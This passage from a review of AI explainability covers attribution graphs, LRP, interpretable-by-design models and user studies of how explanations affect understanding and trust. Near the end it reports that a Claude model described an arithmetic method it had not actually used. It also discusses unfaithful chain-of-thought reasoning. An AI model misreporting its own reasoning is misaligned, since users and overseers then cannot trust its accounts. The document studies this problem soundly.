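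In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also included a shortcut that skipped the Texas step. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

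This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step for this prompt, but it does not show how often the model does so. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as "existence proofs" and report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme word about half the time. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features. The evidence therefore supports saying that the model sometimes plans its rhymes, but not that it always does.

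A single explanation can, however, disprove a claim about the whole model. One well-tested case of planning is enough to disprove the claim that this model never plans ahead, and the output at (2, 1) is enough to disprove the claim that raising x2 always raises the score.

To support broader claims, researchers would have to analyse many graphs, and people still do much of that work by hand. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts derive each prompt's final circuit from its graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automate the grouping of features, which could make large searches practical. The latter method has so far been tested on one model and 15 reference graphs.

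Researchers can also study the replacement model's weights directly, since they stay the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues did this successfully for the addition of small numbers but found the weights generally harder to interpret than the graphs. Other researchers instead train sparse models whose circuits are easier to read.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses the term "attribution graph" in a second sense, for a graph that shows how the words of a prompt and an answer influence later words, without including the model's internal features.

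### What a sample of outputs can show

Søgaard correctly observes that any local method can produce statistics about a whole model, but those statistics describe the model only on inputs like those in the sample. The rarer a behaviour is, the more likely a sample is to miss it. If a model relies on a source tag for a fifth of horse images, the chance that ten random horse images all miss this behaviour is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If another flaw affects one image in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 images will miss it about 37% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 will miss it about 5% of the time. Even if one heatmap reveals the flaw, the analyst may still average it away or treat it as an outlier.

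A larger sample of explanations does not show how the model handles kinds of input that are missing from the sample. If x1 exceeded x2 for every past applicant, even ten million LRP explanations would yield only the rule 3·x1 − x2. For a new applicant at (1, 4), that rule gives a score of −1, but the network returns 5.

Combining explanations also cannot correct an error that they all share. For example, the z⁺ rule gives x2 a relevance of 1 at (2, 1) and 2 at (1, 2), so no average or clustering of its scores could reveal that x2 sometimes lowers the output. Averaging reduces random noise, but a consistent error looks more convincing when it appears in thousands of explanations.

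Two explanations from the basic LRP rule would be enough to recover both of the example network's rules, but not to show that it has no others. A large network has far too many such rules for anyone to check them all. A local method can therefore describe the whole of a large network only in the limited sense of describing its behaviour on a stated population of inputs.

### Whether a method or its use belongs in a cell

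LRP scores can explain one refused loan or help show how a model treats a whole class of images. What the scores explain therefore depends on how people use them, so it is better to classify the complete procedure than the algorithm it starts from.

| Procedure | What it explains | Inputs the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| LRP or CRP heatmap | Single output | One input |
| SpRAy | Patterns in the model's behaviour | Inputs like those in the dataset |
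| Reference images in CRP | Role of an internal unit | Inputs like those in the dataset, for a stated class |
| CRANE | Role of a group of neurons | Texts and tests like those used |
| Relevance patching | Components needed for a task | Prompts from the same templates |
| Attribution graph | Single output | One prompt |

A taxonomy that lists LRP as both local and global hides the extra steps and evidence that global use requires. SpRAy should have its own entry under the whole model, with a note of the dataset used.

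The intended effect of an explanation changes with the object it explains. A single heatmap can help a developer understand one error, whereas SpRAy can help them decide whether the error is common enough to justify retraining the model.

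## Models that are interpretable by design

Interpretability by design means restricting the model in advance, whereas the methods so far all start from a finished model. Rudin holds that the right restriction depends on the field. It might limit the number of inputs or require that the score never falls when a certain input rises.

"Interpretable by design" therefore describes when someone addressed interpretability, but not whether a reader can explain one output or the whole model, or what the reader gains from the explanation. Speith also separates timing from whether an explanation is local or global.

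### Scoring systems and rule lists

A sparse linear model adds up a few weighted inputs. If the weights are small whole numbers, the model is a scoring system, which people can work out on paper. Rudin gives an example with five items that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. Two or more prior arrests add 1 point, a prior arrest under a local ordinance adds 1, and an age of 18 to 24 at release adds 1. An age of 40 or more subtracts 1. The remaining item adds 1 point for a longer arrest record. The total gives the risk:

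| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Someone released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a predicted risk of 73.1%. Someone released at 45 with the same record scores 0 and has a predicted risk of 26.9%. The five items and the table explain both results because they make up the whole model.

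A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the output. Rudin's example predicts arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

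These rules look like a person's rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found them in data from Florida by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can rule out most of them without checking each one, and it found the best list in under a minute. Older algorithms add one condition at a time and never re-evaluate the whole model, so they may use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate.

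Anyone who reads this list can see that it treats 19-year-old men and women differently, and a defendant could object to that. A judge can also see that it ignores how serious the current charge is. COMPAS, which is proprietary, also ignores the seriousness of the charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

### Additive models

An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

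f(x) = b + g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … + gn(xn)

Here b is a constant and each g is a function of one input. Each function's curve can rise, level off or fall, so it could show, for example, that debts matter only above a certain amount.

Because an additive model has no interactions between inputs, it can only approximate the example network. Take nine applicants whose x1 and x2 are each 0, 1 or 2. The additive model that best fits the network's scores for them (by squared error) has a constant of 2.89, their average score, and these curves:

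| Value of the input | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1, for x1 | −1.89 | −0.22 | 2.11 |
| g2, for x2 | 0.11 | −0.22 | 0.11 |

The applicant at (2, 1) scores 2.89 + 2.11 − 0.22 = 4.78. These three terms explain that score exactly, and the constant and the two curves describe the whole model. An additive model therefore falls into both categories on the object axis, single predictions and whole models.

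The terms still depend on a reference point. The 2.11 for x1 is relative to the average of these applicants. If the designer shifted the curve so that g1(0) = 0 and lowered the constant to match, the term for x1 would be 4.00 and every score would stay the same. Differences along a curve don't depend on the reference point, so raising x1 from 1 to 2 adds 2.33 for everybody in either case.

In the network, raising x2 from 0 to 2 lowers the score by 2 when x1 is 2 and raises it by 2 when x1 is 0. The additive model averages these effects into a nearly flat curve, so its scores differ from the network's by up to 1.11. Yet if the lender accepts scores of 4 or more, the additive model and the network make the same decision about all nine applicants. The single rule "accept if x1 is at least 2" also gives the same nine decisions, but it would refuse another applicant at (1, 4), whom the network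 accepts with a score of 5. How much accuracy a simple model loses depends on which cases we test and on whether we compare scores or decisions.

Designers can recover some interactions by adding terms for pairs of inputs, but 50 inputs form 1,225 pairs, which is too many for a user to read a chart of each.

### The case for such models in high-stakes decisions

Rudin (2019) argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation is wrong in 10% of cases, its users may not know which ones.

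Even an explanation that predicts every output of a model may use different inputs from the model. Rudin makes this objection to the 2016 analysis of COMPAS by Angwin and colleagues, who fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so their model could have imitated COMPAS without using the same inputs. This is a good objection to the linear model, but it does not affect their finding about unequal error rates, which came from comparing COMPAS's predictions with what happened.

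Complicated models also create more opportunities for clerical mistakes. If each of the roughly 130 entries for COMPAS has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. The rule list needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences, so about 3% of its forms would contain an error.

The argument would matter less if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off, and offers two main pieces of evidence. The rule list made about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the results and correcting the data brought much larger improvements. A readable model may therefore end up more accurate, because people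 notice problems in the data.

Matching COMPAS does not show that a rule list can match the best neural network, because experts designed COMPAS from questionnaires instead of training it on data. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. Rudin adds that standard machine-learning models predict reoffending about as well as interpretable ones, but limits the general claim of similar accuracy to data whose inputs each mean something on their own, such as ages and numbers of arrests but not pixels.

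Speith reports the more common view that interpretable models usually perform worse than opaque ones, and mentions Rudin's dissent in a footnote, but Speith's review covers taxonomies and doesn't test accuracy. A well-known chart of the trade-off from DARPA, the American defence research agency, is no better evidence, since Rudin points out that its axes have no units and that it isn't based on data. When the data are tables of meaningful inputs, it seems fair to ask whoever proposes a black box to show that it is more accurate. For images and text, any loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model has to be measured separately for each design.

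Other objections are that interpretable models need more expert time and that a company can hardly charge for each prediction if the model fits on a card. Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. Some also worry that people will game a published model. Rudin's reply, that a well-designed score would reward only real improvement, is too optimistic. A credit score may count something that is only correlated with reliability, such as having held an account for years, and applicants could learn to imitate it without becoming more reliable.

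Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Even someone who believes there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability should support the milder version, because it would produce the missing measurements of that trade-off.

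### Prototype networks

For complex data such as images, Rudin suggests models that reason from cases. A prototype network stores a set of prototypes, often patches of training images, and classifies a new image by comparing it with them:

1. The lower layers turn each patch of the new image into a list of numbers.
2. The network measures how far these numbers are from those of each prototype and converts the distance into a similarity.
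3. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results.

A bird's score for "sparrow" might be 2 × 0.9 for its beak plus 1 × 0.4 for its wing, for a total of 2.2. The user sees each matching patch beside its prototype. The full set of prototypes also partly explains the whole model, by showing which cases it compares every image with.

The network judges similarity by comparing lists of numbers, which may not match the similarity a user sees in the pictures. Suppose a lender's prototype network described applicants by the example network's h1 and h2. Applicants at (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) both have h1 = 3 and h2 = 0, so the network would treat them as a perfect match, although a loan officer would see two different people. Similarly, a patch might match a prototype because of its colour or blur when the user assumes the beak's shape was responsible.

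The sum in step 3 is exact, but the user cannot learn from it why the model treats two patches as similar. A developer would need a post-hoc method such as LRP to find out, so a model can be interpretable by design in its last step and still need post-hoc explanation for the rest.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses named concepts where a prototype network uses patches. One part of the network estimates the concepts from the input, and another computes the output from the concepts alone:

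input → concepts → output

Developers therefore need training data with labels for the concepts as well as the outputs. If the second part is linear, the output is a weighted sum of the concepts. A lender's model might compute a score as 5 × (stable income) − 4 × (heavy debts). For an applicant with a stable income of 0.8 and heavy debts of 0.3, the score is 4 − 1.2 = 2.8. If the applicant shows that the debts have been repaid, an officer can set that concept to zero, which raises the score to 4, enough for the loan. Few post-hoc explanations let a user correct a decision this directly.

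This depends on each concept's value carrying only the information its name describes. Training rewards accurate outputs, so the network may use small differences in a concept's value to pass on other information, which is called leakage. For example, "stable income" might be 0.80 for applicants from one district and 0.84 for otherwise identical applicants from another. An officer would read both values as "high", but the applicants' scores would differ by 0.2 because of where they live.

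*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Changing the concept would still alter the output by exactly the predicted amount, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem. Koh and colleagues' remedy was to train the concept part separately and give the second part the true concept labels, which removes the reward for encoding any other information in the concepts.

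### A language model with a bottleneck

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, built a concept bottleneck into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. An automatic annotator labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. For each token it might write, the model computes

score = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts have names, the unknown concepts are patterns the model found without labels, and the residual is whatever neither group captures. The equation is exact, but up to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to a score, so a reader may face 160 contributions, most of them unnamed.

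After the second stage of training, the concepts accounted for 87.6% of the score on average. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because it includes the unnamed concepts and ignores plus and minus signs. If the named concepts contributed 6, the unnamed ones −4 and the residual 1, the measure would be 10/11, or 91%, even though the residual made up a third of the final score of 3. The names are also uncertain. People who reviewed the lists of typical words behind a sample of concepts rated 17% of the lists as incoherent or noisy and another 27% as borderline.

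The bottleneck's effect on accuracy is hard to isolate. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 46.4%, against 65.4% for LLaMA3 8B. But the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the bottleneck may not have caused the gap.

Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the bottleneck, which is a fairer comparison, and concluded that the loss in performance does not grow with scale. Their estimates are rough, partly because the concept library took up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Some trade-off between interpretability and performance still seems to remain. They kept the residual because the model lost too much ability without it, even though removing it would have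 let the concepts account for the entire score.

They do not claim that people can understand the entire model. The bottleneck comes after all the ordinary transformer layers, so a reader can learn that a concept raised a word's score but not how the network detected that concept in the text.

### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers tried to make those inner layers readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

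The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well, fixing the removed parts at their average values. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention step copies this information to the end of the quoted text.

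Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to predict an error that nobody had been looking for.

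These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and each of the three circuits the researchers studied closely took about a day's work. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce a frontier model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes the training as needing much more computation than usual and reports that keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains hard.

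Finding small circuits for chosen tasks does not make the rest of the model readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested weights one at a time. They removed a weight, found where in a text the model's predictions changed most, had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, and checked the rule on new text. By their strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from the OpenAI model passed. In a second sparse model, 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same architecture. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description, and even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

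*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits how many neurons are active instead of how many weights the model has. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, uses only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main block for any token. A language model described what activates each of 100 neurons, then used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in new passages. These judgments were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to predict text as well as the ordinary one.

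Korznikov and colleagues also searched for the neurons behind single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. Removing those 11 left "eat" with a fifth of its original probability, so other neurons could partly support the same prediction. The model was sparse by design, but finding these neurons took a separate search after training.

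### Networks written without training

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write a network's weights directly in code instead of training it. The agent then tested the network's performance and revised the network. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, the networks answered every new test example correctly in 13 tasks such as sorting and multiplication.

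One network finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the pair (A, B) with their difference and the smaller number. Starting from 12 and 8, this gives (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, 0), so the answer is 4. The network repeats the step 1,000 times, exactly as many as 999 and 1 require. Anyone who understands the procedure can work out that 9,999 and 1 would need 10,000 steps, and so predict that the network will fail on longer numbers without running it.

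Language tasks were harder. The agent's networks beat the simplest baseline, which always gives the most common answer, on three of four tasks, but not on recognising paraphrases. The best network for judging whether a review is positive relies on 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a rule that reverses praise after words like "not". A person could check why it misjudged a particular review, but would struggle to keep all the patterns in mind.

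To test readability, Mehta and colleagues had an AI model describe each network in at most 200 words and a fresh session rebuild the network from that description. The rebuilt networks were still perfect on the 13 tasks and lost about 1.4 percentage points on language. This accuracy is weak evidence of readability, because an AI model that has already learned the standard algorithms may not need the description. Network size is better evidence. On the 13 tasks, the rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for networks built without a description. The descriptions evidently captured the designs, but the test did not require a person to understand them.

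### Which placements survive

The table shows what a reader can explain from each kind of model.

| Model | Single output | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Short rule list or scoring system | Yes | Yes |
| Additive model with a few curves | Yes | Yes |
| Very large decision tree | Yes, by following one path | No |
| Prototype network | The final sum, but not the similarities | Which prototypes it uses |
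| Concept bottleneck, including Steerling-8B | The final sum, but not how the network detects concepts | How concepts affect outputs |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Only after a further search | Circuits for selected tasks |
| Network written by an agent | Yes | Yes, if the algorithm is short |

Yao classifies interpretable models as a source of expectations about the whole model. This is right for short rule lists, small additive models and short handwritten algorithms, wrong for very large trees, and only partly right for the others. A single entry for "interpretable models" in a grid is therefore too coarse, and "by design" should have a separate column, next to a note of which steps of the computation people can read.

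These models are also meant to help their users in different ways. A refused applicant can check every point a scoring system assigned and contest the result, but can contest a concept bottleneck's output only if the concepts match their names. A sparse transformer mostly helps researchers predict and find errors. Experiments with users are needed to test whether people do any of this better with a readable model.

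## Measured effects on users

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) tested the expectation that a readable scoring system helps a refused applicant more than a post-hoc explanation of a neural network does. The participants, 400 adults in France, had to imagine that an AI system had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months.

One group of 100 received no explanation. Another saw a scoring system that showed the points for each of six facts about the application. The other two groups learned about a refusal by a neural network. One received Shapley values for the six facts, and the other received counterfactuals with the loan amount or duration that would have led to acceptance. Everyone rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 and then answered test questions, two for each ability.

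| Measure | No explanation | Scoring system | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says they understand the algorithm (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Knows which facts counted for or against them (0–2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Says they could change the application to get the loan (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Picks changes that would help (0–2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
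| Says they could predict the result of another application (1–7) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Predicts the effect of other facts (0–2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

People who saw Shapley values were best at saying which facts had counted for and against them. They also felt more able to change their application than people without an explanation, but did hardly any better when they had to pick a change. This weakness comes partly from the method. In the example network, the Shapley values at (1, 2) are 2 for x1 and 1 for x2. An applicant could reasonably conclude that x1 matters twice as much, but raising either input by 1 would reach the cut-off of 4.

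Counterfactuals helped people pick changes, but people who saw them were worse at predicting the effect of other facts than the group without an explanation. John-Mathews thinks counterfactuals distract people from any fact they leave out, and warns that companies could use them to manipulate applicants. The evidence for this is weak. The table allows 18 comparisons with the group that had no explanation, so about one would look significant by chance even if explanations had no effect. The counterfactuals also covered only the loan's amount and duration, while the prediction questions were about property and past approvals. Showing a counterfactual for every fact might produce a different result.

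The results also depend on the task. One of the correct answers was that asking for €3,500 would improve the applicant's chances more than asking for €1,000, which few people would expect. Without an explanation, people averaged 0.49 correct changes out of 2, less than they would have got by choosing at random among the three answers offered. Explanations that corrected a wrong expectation therefore had an advantage in this test, and the differences might be smaller for a model that behaved as people expect.

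The scoring system improved all six measures and was the only explanation that covered the whole model. This is good evidence for readable models with six inputs, but it doesn't show that people would do as well with sixty inputs.

A pilot study in *LIMEtree* (2020) found a similar gap between confidence and performance. Every participant called LIME's explanations easy or very easy to use, but they answered 25% more questions correctly with a small decision tree that imitated the model than with LIME, whichever they saw first.

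### Predicting what the model will do

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) summarizes a study in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,250 laypeople to estimate a model's output. Participants did better when the model used two inputs instead of eight and displayed its weights. This supports the claim that small, transparent models are predictable, but the model was linear, so participants only had to multiply and add. Alqaraawi and colleagues note that the result may not carry over to more complex models.

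Their own experiment is one of the few user studies of LRP heatmaps, and like most of them it was small. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether the image classifier VGG-16 would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the classifier's results. Half of the participants also saw an LRP heatmap for every example, but never for the photograph they were asked about.

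People predicted 60.7% of the results correctly with heatmaps and 55.1% without them. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. Heatmaps did not change how confident people were.

The choice of photographs makes these percentages hard to interpret. The classifier reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, including 4 where it was wrong. Someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%, well above either group's score. Participants did not know this proportion, but they could have guessed it because the classifier had also reported the animal in 9 of every 12 examples.

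People expected the classifier to be right far more often than it was. Across both groups, they predicted 79% of its correct detections but only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses. Heatmaps are poorly suited to explaining misses, because they have little to highlight when the classifier finds no evidence of a horse. A developer would see a nearly blank heatmap and still not know which missing feature mattered.

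Heatmaps changed what people noticed. Among participants who saw heatmaps, 84% of the features they thought the classifier used were things a heatmap could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% among those who saw none. The other features were general properties such as background or image quality. This does not show that heatmaps directed people to the right features. If poor lighting caused an error, a heatmap highlighting a horse's legs could make that harder to discover.

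### Which cases people see

People who study explanations of single outputs also learn from which outputs they are shown. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of this selection. They trained three agents to play the video game Pac-Man with different goals, such as avoiding ghosts at all costs, and showed 133 online workers short video summaries of each agent. Some summaries used typical moments, and others used varied moments where the choice of move mattered a lot. For each kind of summary, half of the workers also saw LRP heatmaps on top of the video.

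Workers who saw the important moments were significantly better at naming the objects that mattered to each agent, and were more satisfied. Heatmaps made no significant difference to any measure, although people who saw both the moments and the heatmaps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies. The study had about 33 people in each condition, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

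The display and the audience probably explain part of this result. Highlighting that moves during a video is hard to follow, and most participants did not mention the heatmaps when they justified their answers. One participant wondered whether an agent that looked around the whole board was better than one that concentrated on a small area. A heatmap cannot show which is better, because that depends on how the game works.

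*Best of both worlds* (2021) seems to show the opposite. Its participants were 69% accurate without explanations, 65% with an explanation of the whole model, and 82% when they also had explanations of single images. No group saw only the explanations of single images, so the gain may have come from those alone or from the combination. Together with the French loan experiment, in which the whole-model explanation did best, these results suggest that neither explaining the whole model nor explaining single decisions is generally better for users. The loan applicants could read a complete scoring system, whereas a summary of how an image classifier treats general concepts omits most of what it does with a particular picture.

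### Judging whether an output is right

An experiment with text shows how much the ranking of methods depends on the task. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, compared nine methods, including LRP with the epsilon rule and two that picked text at random. They recruited 367 online workers for product reviews and 121 students and graduates in technical subjects for abstracts of scientific papers. Participants had three tasks:

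- Choose the better of two classifiers after seeing the text each had relied on.
- Guess a classifier's answer from three pieces of evidence, without seeing the full text.
- Guess the true answer when the classifier was unsure, after seeing its answer, its probabilities and the evidence for and against.

A confident correct answer scored 1 and a confident wrong answer scored −1. These are the average scores for the abstracts:

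| What participants saw | Choose the better classifier | Guess the classifier's answer | Guess the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, single words | 0.03 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| LRP, single words | −0.03 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| LRP, short phrases | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Random short phrases | −0.12 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

LIME was by far the best of these methods for guessing the classifier's answer, but it did not help people guess the true one. LRP did better on all three tasks when the researchers displayed phrases of two to four words instead of single words, even though the phrase scores were sums of the same word scores. Single words from LRP did no better than random phrases on two of the tasks. Part of the apparent difference between methods therefore comes from how the explanations were displayed.

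In the third task, which is closest to a real decision, LRP phrases helped people accept the unsure classifier's correct answers but not reject its wrong ones, a difference the average score doesn't show. When the classifier was right, people scored 0.60 with LRP phrases and 0.29 with random ones. When it was wrong, they scored −0.26 and −0.25. With product reviews, the benefit for correct answers nearly disappeared (0.60 against 0.54).

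The online workers also could not tell the better review classifier from the worse one with any method, and no method did significantly better than random text. When two explanations were of similar quality, people tended to prefer the one with more highlighted text. A developer who tested only whether people liked a method could therefore improve its test results by highlighting more text.

In *Minimalistic Explanations*, Schuessler and Weiß (2019) cut out the parts of a photograph that LIME or a person had chosen as the reason for a label, and asked 20 researchers to name the object (15 returned the questionnaire). Participants recognised it 76% of the time when the label was right and 19% when it was wrong, so a cut-out that nobody can recognise might warn users that the label is wrong. The trust ratings are less useful, because participants rated their trust in the classifier after the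 wrong labels had been marked. They trusted it less when the label was wrong. According to the abstract, explanations made by people received 79% higher trust ratings than LIME's. However, the averages in the results, 3.83 and 2.99 out of 5, differ by only 28%, and the 79% matches the difference in trust between right and wrong labels.

The strongest result for better decisions comes from factory inspectors. In experiments by Senoner and colleagues, heatmaps that marked suspicious areas of circuit boards raised the inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and on sound boards) from 88.6% to 96.3%. The inspectors found 93% of the defects, up from 82%, and worked no more slowly. These experts knew what a sound board looks like, so they could check the marked area and judge whether the model was right. A refused loan applicant who sees that "payment history" has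 a high score has no comparable way to check it. The benefit probably depends on this audience and task at least as much as on the method.

### Trust and reliance

An explanation that contains no information may still increase people's trust in an output. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake reviews. Highlighting words in the reviews increased people's trust in the model's predictions, even when the researchers had chosen the words at random. Showing explanations without the model's answer improved people's judgments slightly, while showing the answer improved them much more.

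A meta-analysis cited in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) found that explanations significantly improved users' performance, though the effect seems to vary with the type of explanation, the task and the user's expertise. The average improvement can be credited to the explanations only if the comparison groups also saw the model's answers.

More detail can also cause over-reliance. Bussone and colleagues gave primary care doctors two versions of a system for diagnosing balance disorders, one with a fuller explanation than the other. Doctors with the fuller version tended to accept its results even though they knew it could be wrong. Their medical training did not prevent this as the inspectors' experience seems to have done, perhaps because a doctor cannot confirm a diagnosis by looking at one spot.

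Truss and colleagues tested explanations written by a language model. They showed 128 people the outputs of several explanation methods, including LIME, heatmaps and SHAP (a widely used way to estimate Shapley values). The seven scenarios ranged from credit risk to circuit boards. Everyone saw each display once on its own and once with a text that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote from the image and some background on the model being explained. With the text, self-rated understanding of how that model worked rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

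Participants reported their own understanding and trust. They didn't have to predict an output or reject a wrong one, so their increased trust may or may not have been justified. Truss and colleagues also found that people whose sense of understanding rose tended to report a larger rise in trust, and this link could account for nearly all of the effect on trust. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove one caused the other, and that a logical-sounding text may create only an illusion of understanding.

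GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to mention any accuracy improvements from the original studies, so its text beside the circuit-board heatmap included the inspectors' rise in accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This scenario was one of the two with the largest gains in both understanding and trust. Participants could have trusted the system more because of those figures, without understanding the heatmap any better. To separate the effect of the figures from that of the explanation, researchers would need a third condition with the figures but no explanation.

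The results were similar among the 75 people who passed every attention check and in an earlier sample of 63 people who read texts by an older model, GPT-4o. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most, which suggests that the benefit depends on the audience. Perceived understanding rose by 0.36 points when the display explained one output and by 0.32 points when it explained the whole model, with no detectable difference between the two.

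### When a language model supplies the reasons

GPT-5.6 Sol was explaining another model, and readers could compare its text with the display. Even in this easier case, the display may misrepresent the model, or the text may misrepresent the display.

Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second problem in *Who Are You Explaining To?*. In their system, language models word the same SHAP scores differently for patients, clinicians and data scientists. One draft for a patient listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction, although both had negative scores and so counted against that prediction. A patient would have had no reason to doubt the draft, since high blood pressure is a well-known risk factor. Another language model in the system compared the draft with the scores and sent it back for correction.

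In the evaluation, judges preferred the system's texts to 11 alternatives for patients and clinicians, but simpler prompts did better for data scientists. This is evidence that the texts suited their readers, but it doesn't show that patients understood the predictions about them. Judges could also have preferred the faulty draft.

A self-explanation is harder to check because there are no scores to compare it with. The Claude model had not added 36 and 59 in the way it described, but only a trace of its internal computation revealed this, and very few users could make such a trace.

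Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is a partial exception. The model writes it before the answer and can use it, so the text may be part of the computation instead of a later account of it. Researchers can alter or delete a step and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the model probably used that step. Otherwise, the step may have been irrelevant to the answer, or the model may have worked out the same thing internally. Even if every written step matters, the model may also have relied on something it never wrote down.

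These ambiguities also affect the measures. Sun developed a framework to examine whether existing measures of faithfulness for written reasoning are reliable, which suggests that a high score on one of them is only weak evidence of faithfulness. Sun also contributed to methods that use highlighted parts of the input to guide the generation of explanations in ordinary language. The highlights give the explanation an external reference to match, but any fault in them can carry over into the explanation.

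*Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments as showing that explanations supporting an AI system's answer cause over-reliance, and that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. The paper hypothesizes that the same explanations could help if users received them only when their trust was low. Someone ignoring good advice might then reconsider it, without users who already trust the system getting another reason to stop checking.

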